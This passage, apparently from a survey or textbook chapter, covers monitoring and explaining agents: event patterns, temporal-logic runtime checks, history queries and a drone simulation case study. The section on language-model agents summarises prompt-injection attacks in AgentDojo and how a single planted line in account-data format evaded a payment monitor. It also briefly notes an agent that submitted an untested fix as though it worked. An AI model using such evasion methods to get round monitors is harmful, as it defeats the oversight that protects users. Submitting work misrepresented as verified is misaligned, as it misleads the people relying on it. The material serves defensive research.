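Patterns can also look for trends, and here a sensible-looking definition can mislead. Parra-Ullauri, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for History-Aware Hyperparameter Optimisation in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to detect when an agent had stopped improving, so that software could try a different discount factor. Their pattern takes the average reward in each of three successive episodes (an episode is one run of the task) and the mean M of those three averages. It treats the reward as stable if

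|R₁ − M| < T, |R₂ − M| < T and |R₃ − M| < T

where R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the episode averages and T is a tolerance.

They acknowledge that a rising reward can count as stable. With averages of 1, 2 and 3 and a tolerance of 2, the mean is 2 and the distances from it are 1, 0 and 1. All are below 2, so the reward counts as stable although it has tripled. The next three episodes, with averages of 4, 5 and 6, also count as stable.

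The pattern measures how spread out the averages are and ignores their order. If the reward rises by the same amount s in every episode, the distances are s, 0 and s, so any steady rise smaller than the tolerance counts as stable. In the experiments, the reward was the number of phone users that the drones connected, and the tolerance was 30. The drones could have gone from 0 users to 700 in 25 episodes, gaining 28 each time, and the pattern would have reported stability throughout. A developer who asked why learning had stalled would then get an explanation, even though learning had not stalled.

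Parra-Ullauri and colleagues therefore added a second condition. The software changes the discount factor only if the mean is also no higher than the best earlier mean. In the example, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean of 5, which is higher than 2, so the software doesn't change the discount factor. This condition prevents a needless change during a steady climb, but not during a recovery. If the best earlier mean was 10 and the agent is climbing back through 4, 5 and 6, the software treats it as stuck. The best mean also starts at 0, so an agent that receives only penalties, like the one crossing the cliff grid, can never exceed it.

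Noisy rewards cause the opposite failure, because they may never stay within the tolerance. The paper suggests measuring spread in other ways or forcing a change after a set number of episodes. To detect a trend, though, a pattern must account for order, for example by requiring the last average to be no higher than the first.

### What a finite record can settle

A CEP pattern describes a situation to detect, whereas runtime verification starts from a rule that the whole run should obey. Developers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds terms like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Software turns each rule into a small checker that reads one event at a time and works out whether the run can still obey the rule.

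For simple rules, it makes little difference whether a developer writes the rule in temporal logic or describes its violation as an event pattern. For example, the rule "never delete a file without approval" is violated by a deletion with no earlier approval. Rules in temporal logic have exact meanings, so software can test them for contradictions before the agent starts.

CEP handles numbers better than plain temporal logic does. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, explains that plain temporal logic cannot express a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window because it cannot add up numbers. A rule that at most 10% of the last 100 decisions may be exploration poses the same problem, but it is an ordinary window query in Esper.

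A monitor has only the record so far, and that limits what it can conclude. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use four verdicts. The run may have satisfied the rule for good or broken it for good, whatever happens next. Otherwise it satisfies or breaks the rule only for now, and later events could reverse that. For a delivery robot, this works out as follows:

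| Rule | When can the record prove a violation? | When can it prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter the laboratory | On the first entry | Only when the run ends |
| Visit the charging point at least once | Only when the run ends | On the first visit |
| Deliver every parcel eventually | Only when the run ends | Only when the run ends |
| Deliver every parcel within ten minutes | When a parcel's ten minutes are up | Only when the run ends |

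While the robot is still running, leaving a parcel undelivered doesn't break the "eventually" rule, because the robot might still deliver it. For a language-model agent, a monitor can decide whether the rule was broken when the session ends. A learning agent that runs for months may have no clear end point, so its developers should usually replace "eventually" with a deadline.

Rules about the past are easier to check. Sakizloglou and colleagues use a medical guideline under which certain patients should receive an antibiotic within the hour before a dental procedure or, failing that, up to two hours after it. The first part can be checked from the record as soon as the procedure takes place, but the second may take another two hours to check. Their software deletes data once no stored query can need it. This is a fourth policy, alongside keeping everything, keeping samples and keeping matches.

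All these verdicts concern the record, which may be incomplete. If the network loses the message about the antibiotic, the monitor will report a violation that never happened.

### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Since late 2025, several groups have applied such rules to the tool calls of language-model agents. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a solver checks each call the model proposes, and the software passes the call on only if the trace would still obey the rules after adding it. If the model produces no acceptable call within a set number of attempts, the software returns an error.

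Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, which can check calls before they run or replay a finished trace. They tested it on customer-service tasks where a written policy permits some requests and forbids others. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
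| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The test suits the method because the benchmark's policies are already close to formal rules. Still, the other two safeguards had the same policies and blocked many legitimate requests.

Compliance also depends on what happens after a violation. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) compared two responses across seven models. Blocking a call with a warning but letting the agent repeat it improved compliance for five models. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule gave the worst results for four of the seven, because the agents lost the chance to recover.

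Rules are much less useful when the trace lacks the events they refer to. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) presents five general rules that require approval before risky actions such as payments and deletions. The rules were checked against AgentDojo, a collection of recorded runs in which attackers plant instructions in emails and other material that an agent reads. On runs by GPT-4o, an older model, they caught 70.1% of successful attacks but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. None of the 6,899 runs contained an approval, so a rule against unapproved payments flagged every payment, and a list of keywords would have worked just as well. Better logging could not have fixed this, because the user in AgentDojo can send only one message, at the start, and cannot approve anything later.

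A rule that used information present in the trace was more precise. It flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account data the agent had read. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, and detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0% of successful attacks. However, Kekatos and colleagues showed that an attacker could write to the history the rule relied on. One planted line in the format of account data cleared 94% of the transfers the rule had flagged. They closed this gap, without reducing detection or adding false alarms, by trusting a recipient only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had made itself. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still evade the rule.

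### Events that nobody foresaw

A pattern finds only what somebody thought to look for. Kekatos and colleagues ran their five rules on a second collection, which contained 483 attacks built from chains of harmless-looking calls. Of these chains, 136 ended in actions outside all five categories, such as changes to a calendar or a spam filter.

One reply is to keep everything for a limited time in a rolling buffer, and to save the buffer's contents permanently when a pattern matches or somebody asks a question. Suppose the corridor robot's monitor holds the last four steps. When the exploration pattern matches at step 6, the monitor saves steps 3 to 6, including the bad trip. This is partly luck, because if the robot had next explored at step 7, the buffer would already have dropped step 3. A longer buffer is less likely to lose such steps, and it often takes little storage. A robot that makes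 a decision every ten seconds produces 8,640 a day, or less than 9 megabytes at a kilobyte each, so its developers could easily keep a month. An agent that makes 100 decisions a second would need about 8.6 gigabytes a day.

Another option is anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal behaviour instead of a particular situation. Q-learning already computes a useful measure of surprise, the difference between the new estimate and the old Q-value. For the corridor robot, this difference is −6 at step 3 and at most 3 in size at every other step. A pattern that keeps every step with a difference larger than 4 in size would save the bad trip, even if nobody had anticipated a crowded corridor. Such a pattern suits "why" questions well, because it keeps the steps that change the Q-values most. But somebody still has to choose the threshold, a slow decline can stay below it, and early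 in training almost every step may exceed it.

Software can also learn event patterns from data and update them automatically, and Parra-Ullauri and colleagues point to systems that do this. Xiao and colleagues tried a similar approach on AgentDojo, where 18.0% of attacks succeeded without a safeguard. General rules reduced this to 5.3%, and rules mined from recorded attacks reduced it to 1.7%. But they tested the mined rules on the same attacks the rules came from, so the 1.7% does not measure how well the rules would handle a new kind of attack. Learning patterns from examples means developers don't have to write them, but somebody must first have recorded the behaviour the patterns describe.

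## Turning the history into an answer on demand

People ask about the events the monitor has stored in ordinary words, but a database needs a query that specifies which objects to fetch, from which period and under what conditions. ETeMoX's explainer component runs queries on the temporal graph and presents the results as plots or text.

### Queries over past versions

An ordinary query reads only the present state of the data. Query languages for temporal graphs add operations that select past versions or test conditions on them. The examples in this table use the corridor robot's ratings (its Q-values). The robot rated B at 6 throughout.

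| Operation | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All versions | Every stored version of an object, with its time | A's ratings: 8, 5, 6.5, 7.25, 7.625 |
| Before | The versions older than the first one that meets a condition | Before A's rating fell below B's: 8 |
| Since | The versions from that moment on | Since A's rating fell below B's: 5, 6.5, 7.25, 7.625 |
| Always | Yes, if every version meets a condition | Was B's rating always 6? Yes |
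| Eventually | Yes, if at least one version meets a condition | Did A's rating eventually fall below 6? Yes |

Developers can combine these operations. For example, the query "Since A's rating fell below B's, has it always stayed below?" selects four versions and tests each one. The answer is no, because A's rating was back up to 6.5 after step 6.

The everyday words "since" and "always" can mislead. "Since the robot explored" could start at step 2 or at step 6, so the developer has to know whether the language counts from the first match or the last. A query with "always" also returns yes when there is nothing to test. If the robot has made no trips since its last repair, the answer is yes whether the developer asks if it has always taken corridor A since then or always taken corridor B. An answer should therefore include the number of versions it is based on.

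Copy-on-write storage creates a version only when something changes, so a query about how long something lasted also has to weight each version by its duration. A was rated higher than B at five of the eight decisions, or 62.5%. Counting stored versions gives 80%, because four of A's five ratings are higher than B's and the low rating of 5 counts only once, although it lasted for three decisions.

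### Three questions about the corridor robot

The supervisor might start by asking how the robot's rating of corridor A has changed. The query fetches all versions of that Q-value with their times, and the explainer plots them. The line falls at step 3, stays flat until step 6 and then climbs. The robot took B at steps 4 and 5 and learned nothing new about A until it explored A at step 6, so the flat part doesn't mean that the corridor was still bad.

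The next question, why the robot took corridor B at step 4, takes several steps:

1. Find the decision at step 4 and follow its links to the two Q-values, which are 5 for A and 6 for B.
2. Compare them with the action. The robot took the corridor it rated higher, so this looks like an ordinary decision.
3. Go back through earlier decisions to the last one where A had the higher rating. This is step 3, where A's rating was 8.
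4. Read what happened in between. The robot took A and received a reward of 2, and the update lowered A's rating from 8 to 5.
5. Put the values into a prepared sentence: "The robot took B because it rated B at 6 and A at 5. It had rated A at 8 until a trip through A at step 3 earned only 2."

Whoever writes the query has to decide how far back it searches. It could go back to the start of the run, since the supervisor might also ask why A's rating had been 8. Stopping at the last change in the ranking works here because one trip caused the whole fall. If A's rating had slipped from 8 to 7, then to 6.2 and then to 5.9, the same query would report only the last and smallest fall. In that case, a better query would return every fall since A's rating was last at its peak.

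Finally, the supervisor asks when the robot last chose the corridor it rated lower. The query works backwards from the newest decision. It checks steps 8 and 7 and stops at step 6, where the robot took A although it rated A at 5 and B at 6.

The data-backup network's monitor avoided searches like this by annotating moments of interest as they happened. Annotation would save little here, because an agent that explores in 9% of its decisions last explored about 11 decisions ago on average, so a backward search is short. It saves far more on rare events and on questions about the whole run. To list every exploration step in the drone simulation from the previous section, a query that uses annotations reads 3,605 entries instead of checking 40,000 decisions. But the software has to test every new decision for a match, even if nobody ever asks the question. A condition added later also doesn't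 cover earlier decisions unless the software goes through the old history once to annotate them.

### Choosing the form of the answer

A plot suits questions about change, partly because a person may notice something they didn't ask about. Queries that use "always" or "eventually" return yes or no, which is hard to trust without evidence. One case is enough to prove that something happened, or that it didn't always happen, so the explainer should show that case, as a query in the next section does for handovers between drones. No single case can prove "never", and if the filter kept only some of the events, that answer means only that the stored events contain no example.

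Text suits people who don't want to read a plot or a list of values. A prepared sentence with blanks, like the one about step 4, sounds mechanical, but it can contain only what the query found.

Questions about the agent's behaviour as a whole need a summary of many decisions. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues used an event graph for their simulated drones, a diagram whose nodes are kinds of event and whose arrows show how often one kind follows another. The stacked patterns from the previous section supplied the counts, such as how often exploration was followed by exploitation or by a fall in reward. The share written on each arrow is its count divided by the total for the node where it starts. In the corridor robot's eight trips, exploration follows two of the five exploitation steps that have a next step, and exploitation follows both exploration steps.

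An exploration step followed 9.02% of the drones' exploration steps and 9.04% of their exploitation steps. The similarity of these figures suggests that the exploration rate stayed constant. If the drones had explored 18% of the time in the first half of the run and never in the second, the overall rate would still have been 9%, but exploration would have followed 18% of exploration steps and only about 8% of exploitation steps.

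The graph also suggests that exploration did little to lower the drones' reward, which fell after 15.4% of exploration steps and 14.0% of exploitation steps. These percentages show only what happened after each step, which the other drone's move may also have affected. Building the graph took expert work, since the researchers chose the nodes and arrows and wrote every pattern by hand.

### Searching for clips and forecasting outcomes

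*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system for people who would rather watch an agent than read about it. The system finds video clips of an agent that match the user's description. In one version, the agent drives a car on a simulated motorway. The user picks a start, an end and a condition from menus, for example "starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4, and stays behind another car throughout". The software translates the query into temporal logic and searches a library of recorded drives.

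Suppose the software searches the corridor robot's trace for a clip that fits the description "starts with A rated higher and ends with B rated higher". A small checker reads the trace forwards until it reaches a possible end, at step 4. A reversed version then reads backwards from there until it reaches a possible start, at step 3. The resulting clip, steps 3 and 4, contains the bad trip and the choice that followed it. The software reads the trace at most twice, so a trace that is twice as long takes about twice as long to search. In tests on the driving agent, the search took about 0.2 seconds on average, less than it took to build the checker or make the video.

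ASQ-IT's clips come from simulations of an agent that has finished training, so they show what its policy tends to do, not what a learning agent did earlier under a policy it no longer has. The search needs only a trace, so it should also work on a stored history. The system returns only clips that match the query. One participant in a user study asked for difficult manoeuvres in the hope of seeing the agent fail, and the researcher had to explain that a failed attempt would not appear. To test whether a certain situation causes a fault, the user also has to search for clips without that situation.

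Other methods explain a decision by what the agent can expect to follow. A Q-value adds up rewards from many future steps and conceals when each one should arrive. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split it up again:

Q(s, a) = O₀ + γO₁ + γ²O₂ + …

Here Oₕ is the reward expected h steps after the agent takes action a in state s, if it follows its policy from then on. The same method works for events, with Oₕ as the probability that the event happens at that step. A separate program, the explainer, learns the expected discounted total over one step, over two steps and so on. Subtracting each total from the next and undoing the discount gives the figure for a single step. The explainer can learn from exploratory behaviour, so it can also forecast what follows actions that the policy would not choose.

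The method was tested on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and can run out of fuel. Every move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. In one position with 10 units left, the forecast shows a probable pickup at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it shows the taxi refuelling first and no pickup until about step 18. Comparing the two forecasts reveals a fuel threshold for refuelling that the agent had learned and nobody had written down. In another position, the agent's preferred move leads to a quick drop-off but has about a 50% chance of running out of fuel. The alternative takes longer and is about as risky. From this, a developer may decide that the penalty for running out of fuel is too small.

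The forecasts were accurate on average, but the worst errors were large. Averaged over ten runs, the largest error in a predicted probability was 0.28 for actions the policy takes and 0.78 for actions it doesn't. An answer to "Why this action and not that one?" may therefore be badly wrong in a few states. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) takes a related approach, modifying the agent's own estimator to predict each of the next several rewards separately.

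Forecasts and histories explain different things. At step 4, a forecast for the corridor robot would show that it expected 6 from B and 5 from A, but not that its low expectation of A came from a single bad trip. A history is less helpful when an action, such as a detour to refuel, makes sense only because of something the agent expects later. A forecast applies only to the policy that the explainer learned about, so the monitor has to save a forecast at each decision if forecasts are to explain the past decisions of an agent that is still learning.

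### Tracing a language-model agent's action to its source

Answering a "why" question about a language-model agent means finding the earlier steps that an action was based on, because the agent has no Q-values to look up. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) defines this task. The input is the history of the run, H = (h₁, …, h_N), one action that the agent took, and a question in ordinary language. The output is the source, which is the step where the relevant basis for the action first took effect, and the intermediate evidence, which is the ordered list of later steps that carried that basis to the action.

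The question is part of the input because one action can have several sources. Suppose an airline's agent cancels a reservation. If an auditor asks which rule allowed it, the source is a passage in the company's policy. If the auditor asks where the reservation number came from, the source is the customer's message. Earlier methods looked for the steps that mattered most to the action overall, so they didn't separate these two sources.

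To test the idea, Liu and colleagues built A3Bench, a set of 1,396 questions about recorded runs in customer service and similar work. The questions cover which policy an action was based on, where a value came from, how an earlier failure affected a later action, and what led to unsafe behaviour. The typical history has about 23 steps. A language model proposed the answers and people checked them, but reviewers flagged 17.6% of the questions because another step was also a plausible source.

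Their method doesn't need access to the model that acted, which is useful because many companies offer their models only as an online service. A small open-weight model reads the record instead:

1. The software writes an alternative action that leaves out whatever the question is about. For a question about a reservation number, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that number.
2. The small model reads the history, followed by the real action and the alternative as two options. The software measures how strongly the model favours the real one, then swaps the options' labels and averages the two results.
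3. It calculates how sensitive this preference is to each token in the history. Call this sensitivity g.
4. It gives each token the weight g × exp(R/τ), where R is the similarity between the token and the question, and τ is a setting that controls how much similarity counts.
5. It adds up the weights in each step and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long steps don't rank highly just because they are long.

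Three small models each rank the steps in this way. If they agree on the top step, the software reports it as the source. Otherwise, another small model chooses among the steps that at least one of them placed in its top three.

On 1,041 questions that Liu and colleagues had not used to tune the method, it found the right source 64.5% of the time. The best of the large models that they simply asked for the source, Claude Sonnet 4.6, managed 60.4%. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the comparison may no longer hold. The overall figures also conceal large differences between kinds of question:

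| Question | Small models combined | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy was the action based on? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to this? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe behaviour? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

An auditor who used the combined method on 20 actions like these could expect about seven wrong sources. That is too many for deciding whom to blame or whether a company followed its own rules. It may be good enough for deciding which steps to read first, since the auditor can then check each one. Choosing the better method for each kind of question would have raised accuracy to about 73%, but that choice depends on already knowing the results.

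When the method gave the wrong source for a value, it picked a later step that repeated the same information in 73.3% of cases. These errors are hard to catch by checking the chosen step. In one case, a customer's postcode first appeared in the result of a tool call at step 12, but the method chose step 17, where the agent used it again. An auditor who opened step 17 would find the right postcode and might not notice the error. For exact values such as postcodes, a text search for the first appearance may work better, provided the agent didn't reformat the value.

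The combined method was weaker still at identifying the intermediate evidence, finding exactly the right set of steps for only 30% of questions, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Liu and colleagues add that even a correct trail describes only the visible history and does not establish what inside the model caused the action. They recommend using the trail to support human judgement.

### Describing a whole run

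An event graph needs labels such as "exploration" and "exploitation", but the right labels are less obvious for an agent that writes, searches and runs code. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a vocabulary called Act-ONOMY in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*. They built it from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in research papers. It has 10 broad actions, such as planning, retrieval and evaluating, divided into 46 narrower ones and then into 120 specific categories. A language model applies the labels to passages in a trace, and each label includes the quotation it is based on.

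In one failed attempt to fix a software bug, the labels showed that the agent concluded its change had worked, noted that it ought to test it, recognised that it couldn't, and submitted the change anyway. Someone who saw only the commands might have missed this. It is less clear that the pattern predicts failure. In a further 32 runs, the agent recognised such a limit and then submitted in 4 of the 16 that failed and 1 of the 16 that succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

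Labels can also look more reliable than they are. In *Canonical Procedural Actions*, Li, Li and Cheng (2026) used two separate runs of a language model to label 32 customer-service traces with 24 categories. The labels overlapped by 98.2%, but when they merged all the categories into one, which makes the labels useless, the overlap rose slightly to 98.6%. Two runs of the same model can also make the same mistakes. For tool calls, a few simple rules based on the tool's name reproduced nearly all the labels, so a developer may need a language model only for the messages. Li and colleagues also record which events support each label, so that a reader can dispute it.

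The layout of a record matters as well as its labels. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, studied researchers who leave an agent to work for hours and then have to make sense of what it did. All 12 people they interviewed had trouble working out what their agents had decided and why. Agents usually present their work as a log in time order, which suits a reader following the run from start to finish. But to compare two findings, the reader has to jump between distant entries and remember the details. Directions the agent considered and dropped are especially hard to find, because they produce no results and may appear only in a sentence in the middle of the log.

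Atlas shows the run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each branch is a direction the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and the reader can open it to see the recorded reason. Fourteen researchers reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary chat window with a document viewer. The chat log contained the same kinds of abandoned direction, but participants often missed them, so recording a decision doesn't ensure that a reader will find it. All 14 preferred Atlas for understanding the agent's decisions, although this doesn't show that they understood the run correctly (a later section covers tests of whether people benefit).

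### Ambiguous questions and missing answers

"Why did the robot take corridor B at step 4?" may mean "Why B and not A?" or "Why B now, when it took A the time before?" In this example, the bad trip explains both. If the robot had been exploring at step 4, "it picked at random" would also answer both questions, but the supervisor might still want to know why it was exploring. The explainer can show its interpretation of the question next to the answer, so that the supervisor can correct a misreading.

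Amitai and colleagues first let people describe the clips they wanted in their own words. One request, from a version based on the video game Frogger, was "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log". Software can't search for that until somebody decides how long "takes time" is. The menus removed this kind of ambiguity, but some users still confused being behind a car with being in front of one, and others ignored the condition on the middle of the clip.

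Vague questions also reduce accuracy for language-model agents. Liu and colleagues scored their method by averaging 1 divided by the rank it gave the right source, so a method that always ranked the right source first would score 1. Their method scored 0.52 on questions about where a particular value came from, but 0.23 on questions about the action's values in general.

Asking a precise question usually depends on an expert. To query a temporal graph, a person has to know the query language and how the trace schema links its objects. Menus are easier to use, but an expert has to choose the options in advance. The motorway menus allow 30,000 queries, yet participants still wanted to ask about the car's speed and its distance from other cars, which the menus didn't cover. A language model could translate free text into queries, which Amitai and colleagues suggest as future work, though they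 warn that it might reduce performance because the menus limit users to what the system can search for. A wrong translation may also run without an error and return a believable answer to a different question.

Many people will skip the query and ask a language model to summarise the trace. Suh and colleagues point out that summaries and follow-up questions help people who already know what they are looking for. Readers can't ask about a choice they don't know the agent made. One researcher they interviewed found only by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 when it should have been 2,000.

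A summary of the corridor robot's eight trips might be "The robot prefers corridor A and sometimes explores B." This reads well and matches the robot's present ratings, but it omits the bad trip at step 3 and wrongly implies that the robot was exploring at steps 4 and 5, when it preferred B. If the software linked each statement to the steps that support it, the supervisor could check what the summary contains, but not what it leaves out. To show the omissions, the software could also list the steps that no statement refers to, which would include the bad trip.

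## A worked case with drones that carry mobile base stations

When a phone mast fails or a crowd overloads it, drones carrying small base stations could provide the missing service if they find good positions. *Event-driven temporal models for explanations* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, 2021) reports the first thorough test of ETeMoX, which used a simulation of this problem. Two drones learned where to fly while the monitor recorded their decisions. The researchers then used the record to find out whether the drones were improving, how much they explored and how well they worked together.

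### The simulation

The simulator scatters 1,050 phone users over a flat area. At each step, a drone moves north, south, east or west, or stays where it is, and the two drones can't occupy the same position. The simulator estimates the signal between every user and every drone, allowing for interference and background noise, and counts a user as connected if the signal is strong enough. The monitored reward is the total number of connected users. Each drone chooses its moves using its own observations and Q-values, and it can earn more by taking users from the other drone.

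A training run had 10 episodes of 2,000 steps. The researchers trained the drones with Q-learning, with SARSA and with a deep Q-network (DQN). The database stored a new version of its graph for each of the two drones at each step, so the full history of a run had 10 × 2,000 × 2 = 40,000 versions. Training ran on a rented cloud machine and ETeMoX ran on a laptop. The paper doesn't report how much the logging slowed the training.

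All three algorithms estimate Q-values. The test shows that one monitor can handle Q-values from either a table or a neural network, but an agent without Q-values would need a different exploration pattern.

### The cost of storing less

The researchers queried the average reward in each episode to see whether the drones were improving. They ran the query on the full history and on three smaller versions containing only every 10th, 100th or 500th step. Table cells with three figures list them in the order Q-learning, SARSA, DQN.

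| Steps kept | Versions | Disk space (MB) | Query time (seconds) | p-value against full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40,000 | 126, 129, 162 | 42.9, 43.2, 42.0 | |
| Every 10th | 4,000 | 15, 16, 24 | 4.7, 4.8, 4.6 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.88 |
| Every 100th | 400 | 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.38 | 0.37, 0.62, 0.39 |
| Every 500th | 80 | 0.95, 0.46, 0.77 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.08 | 0.0001, 0.002, 0.005 |

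At this scale, disk space was hardly a problem, since 162 MB fits on any laptop. The wait of about 43 seconds would be more of a nuisance to a developer with several questions, but keeping only every 10th step cut it to less than 5 seconds. Disk use fell a little less steeply than the number of versions. For DQN, a tenth of the versions took 15% of the space, probably because more of the graph changes in ten steps than in one, so copy-on-write saves less.

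Sampling wasn't really necessary for this question. The CEP engine receives every reward before it filters anything, so it could add them up and store ten exact averages. Sampling is more useful when nobody knows in advance which trend someone will ask about.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

The p-values come from t-tests, which compare the difference between two means with the spread inside each group. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups differed only by chance. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues called anything below 0.05 significant. Of the three partial histories, only the one with every 500th step differed significantly from the full history. They concluded that a history with every 10th step gives an accurate picture of the run.

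They may well be right, but the test can't establish it. Each history provides only ten episode averages, and those averages vary a lot as the drones learn. Suppose their standard deviation is 50 users. An ordinary t-test with ten averages on each side then finds a significant difference only if the two means are at least 47 users apart. A sampled history that overstated the reward by 40 users in every episode would pass, with a p-value of about 0.09. Less data makes the test easier to pass. With three episodes instead of ten, the history could be wrong by up to 113 users and still pass.

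A paired t-test compares the two values for each episode, so it would detect a constant error of 40 users but miss errors that cancel out. If the sampled history overstated the number of users by 30 in five episodes and understated it by 30 in the other five, the mean difference would be zero and the p-value 1, although a developer could easily pick the wrong episode as the best.

To argue that two records are equivalent, a researcher has to first decide how large an error would matter, say five users, and then show that the errors are smaller. This case doesn't need a statistical test, because the researchers had both the full history and the samples. They could subtract one set of averages from the other and report the largest error.

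A simpler check in the paper is more convincing than the p-values. A developer might want to know which episode was best, and the history that kept only every 10th step identified the same one as the full history for all three algorithms: the third for Q-learning, the seventh for SARSA and the ninth for DQN.

The failure at every 500th step suggests that the sample was wrong in a consistent direction. Four random steps from each episode would give imprecise averages, but these should be too high about as often as too low, so a t-test would seldom find a significant difference. Here it found one for all three algorithms. The pattern keeps steps whose number is divisible by 500, so it takes the same four moments from every episode. If the numbering starts at 0, one of them is the first step, when the drones have had no time to find the users. Choosing the steps at random would avoid this bias.

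Even if the average rewards matched perfectly, we would learn little about other questions. The handover query described below compares moments three steps apart. A history that keeps only every 10th step never contains two such moments, so the query would find no handovers even if there were many.

### Exploration in the three runs

In the second experiment, the researchers stored only the decisions that matched their exploration pattern, meaning that the chosen move had a lower Q-value than the best one.

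| Algorithm | Decisions that matched | Share of 40,000 | Disk space (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 562 | 1.41% | 8.8 |
| SARSA | 3,195 | 7.99% | 18 |
| DQN | 3,126 | 7.82% | 21 |

The same rule, run as a query on the full history, picked out the same steps. This is a good check on the software, because two separate programs agreed. It doesn't test the rule itself, since both would make the same mistake when a random draw landed on the top-rated move.

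The paper doesn't state the exploration rate. If the drones moved at random 10% of the time and chose evenly among their five moves, the pattern should match about 3,200 decisions, give or take 110, which fits the counts for both SARSA and DQN. Parra Ullauri's thesis mentions a setting of 90% exploitation, but in connection with the separate run that produced 3,605 exploration steps. So 10% is only a reasonable guess for SARSA and DQN.

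The Q-learning count is harder to explain. It would fit an exploration rate of about 1.8%, so perhaps the developers used a different setting. Or the rate may have been the same and the pattern missed most of the random moves, because it can't detect exploration when the Q-values are tied or all zero. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues acknowledge that ties can make exploration look like exploitation. But SARSA keeps the same kind of table, and the pattern seems to have detected nearly all of its random moves.

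The difference matters because the researchers drew on it to suggest that a developer could improve Q-learning by giving it more time to explore. If the drones were already exploring more than 1.41% of the time, this advice addresses a problem they didn't have. Q-learning also connected the most users of the three, so a lack of exploration can't have hurt its performance very badly. Logging the exploration rate with each decision would have shown whether 1.41% was an undercount, with almost no extra work.

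Q-learning's 562 exploration steps took 8.8 MB on disk, whereas the 400 steps in its sample of every 100th step took 1.7 MB. The paper gives no specific reason why 1.4 times as many versions took five times the space. Developers who need to plan storage for a pattern should probably measure its disk use on a trial run.

### Counting handovers

A handover occurs when a user's connection passes from one base station to another. The developers of the simulation expected few handovers. They assumed ideal communication between the drones, so frequent handovers would suggest poor coordination.

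The query works through every user, drone and step in the full history:

1. Find a step at which the user's signal from one drone is above 40.
2. Look three steps ahead, a window the developer suggested to allow time for the transition.
3. Report a handover if the signal from the other drone is now above 40 and also stronger than the signal from the first.

Each result includes the evidence for it. In episode 3 of the SARSA run, for example, user 477 had a signal of 80.8 from drone 1 at step 912 and 81.4 from drone 2 at step 915. A developer can go to those steps and see where the drones were.

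There were 10 × 2,000 × 2 × 1,050 = 42 million cases to check.

| Algorithm | Handovers reported | Share as printed | Correct share | Per simulated step | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1,784 | 0.000042% | 0.0042% | 0.09 | 15 minutes |
| SARSA | 590 | 0.000014% | 0.0014% | 0.03 | 19 minutes |
| DQN | 82,176 | 0.0019% | 0.20% | 4.1 | 2 hours 12 minutes |

The percentages in the paper are a hundred times too small. Dividing 1,784 by 42 million gives 0.000042, or 0.0042%, but the paper prints 0.000042%. Parra Ullauri's thesis repeats the error.

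Even the correct percentages make handovers look rarer than they were, because most of the 42 million cases involve users who had no connection to lose. The number per step is easier to interpret. With DQN, the query returned about four handovers at every step. DQN's average rewards in the chart range from roughly 50 to 150 connected users, so around 3% or more of connected users were handed over at each step.

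The long query times are also a practical problem. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues attribute them to the number of cases, but that number was the same for all three algorithms, and the DQN query still took more than eight times as long as the Q-learning query. They suggest annotating handovers as they happen, which would help only if the developer had thought of handovers before the run.

### What the query counts

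The table counts query matches, and the number of real handovers could be quite different. One handover can match three times because the query starts afresh from every step. If a user switches drones between steps 912 and 913, the query finds the switch when it compares step 910 with 913, 911 with 914, and 912 with 915.

A more serious weakness is that the query, as printed, doesn't check that the first drone had the stronger signal to begin with. If a user receives a steady signal of 45 from drone 1 and 60 from drone 2, the user stays with drone 2 throughout, but the query reports a handover from drone 1 to drone 2 at every step. Fifty such users would generate 82,000 matches in 1,640 steps, which is less than one episode, without a single handover.

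Whether this happened depends on how the simulator handles interference. If each drone's signal counts as interference for the other, a user can't have a strong signal from both at once, and only real switches will match. Otherwise, the query may mostly measure how far the drones' coverage overlaps, which is still useful to know, rather than switches. The developer could remove the doubt by requiring the first drone's signal to be stronger at the start and counting each switch once.

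### An explanation that contradicts its own data

The researchers used the recorded handovers to help explain the rewards. Q-learning connected the most users and DQN the fewest, and the Q-learning drones had fewer handovers than the drones that used SARSA or DQN.

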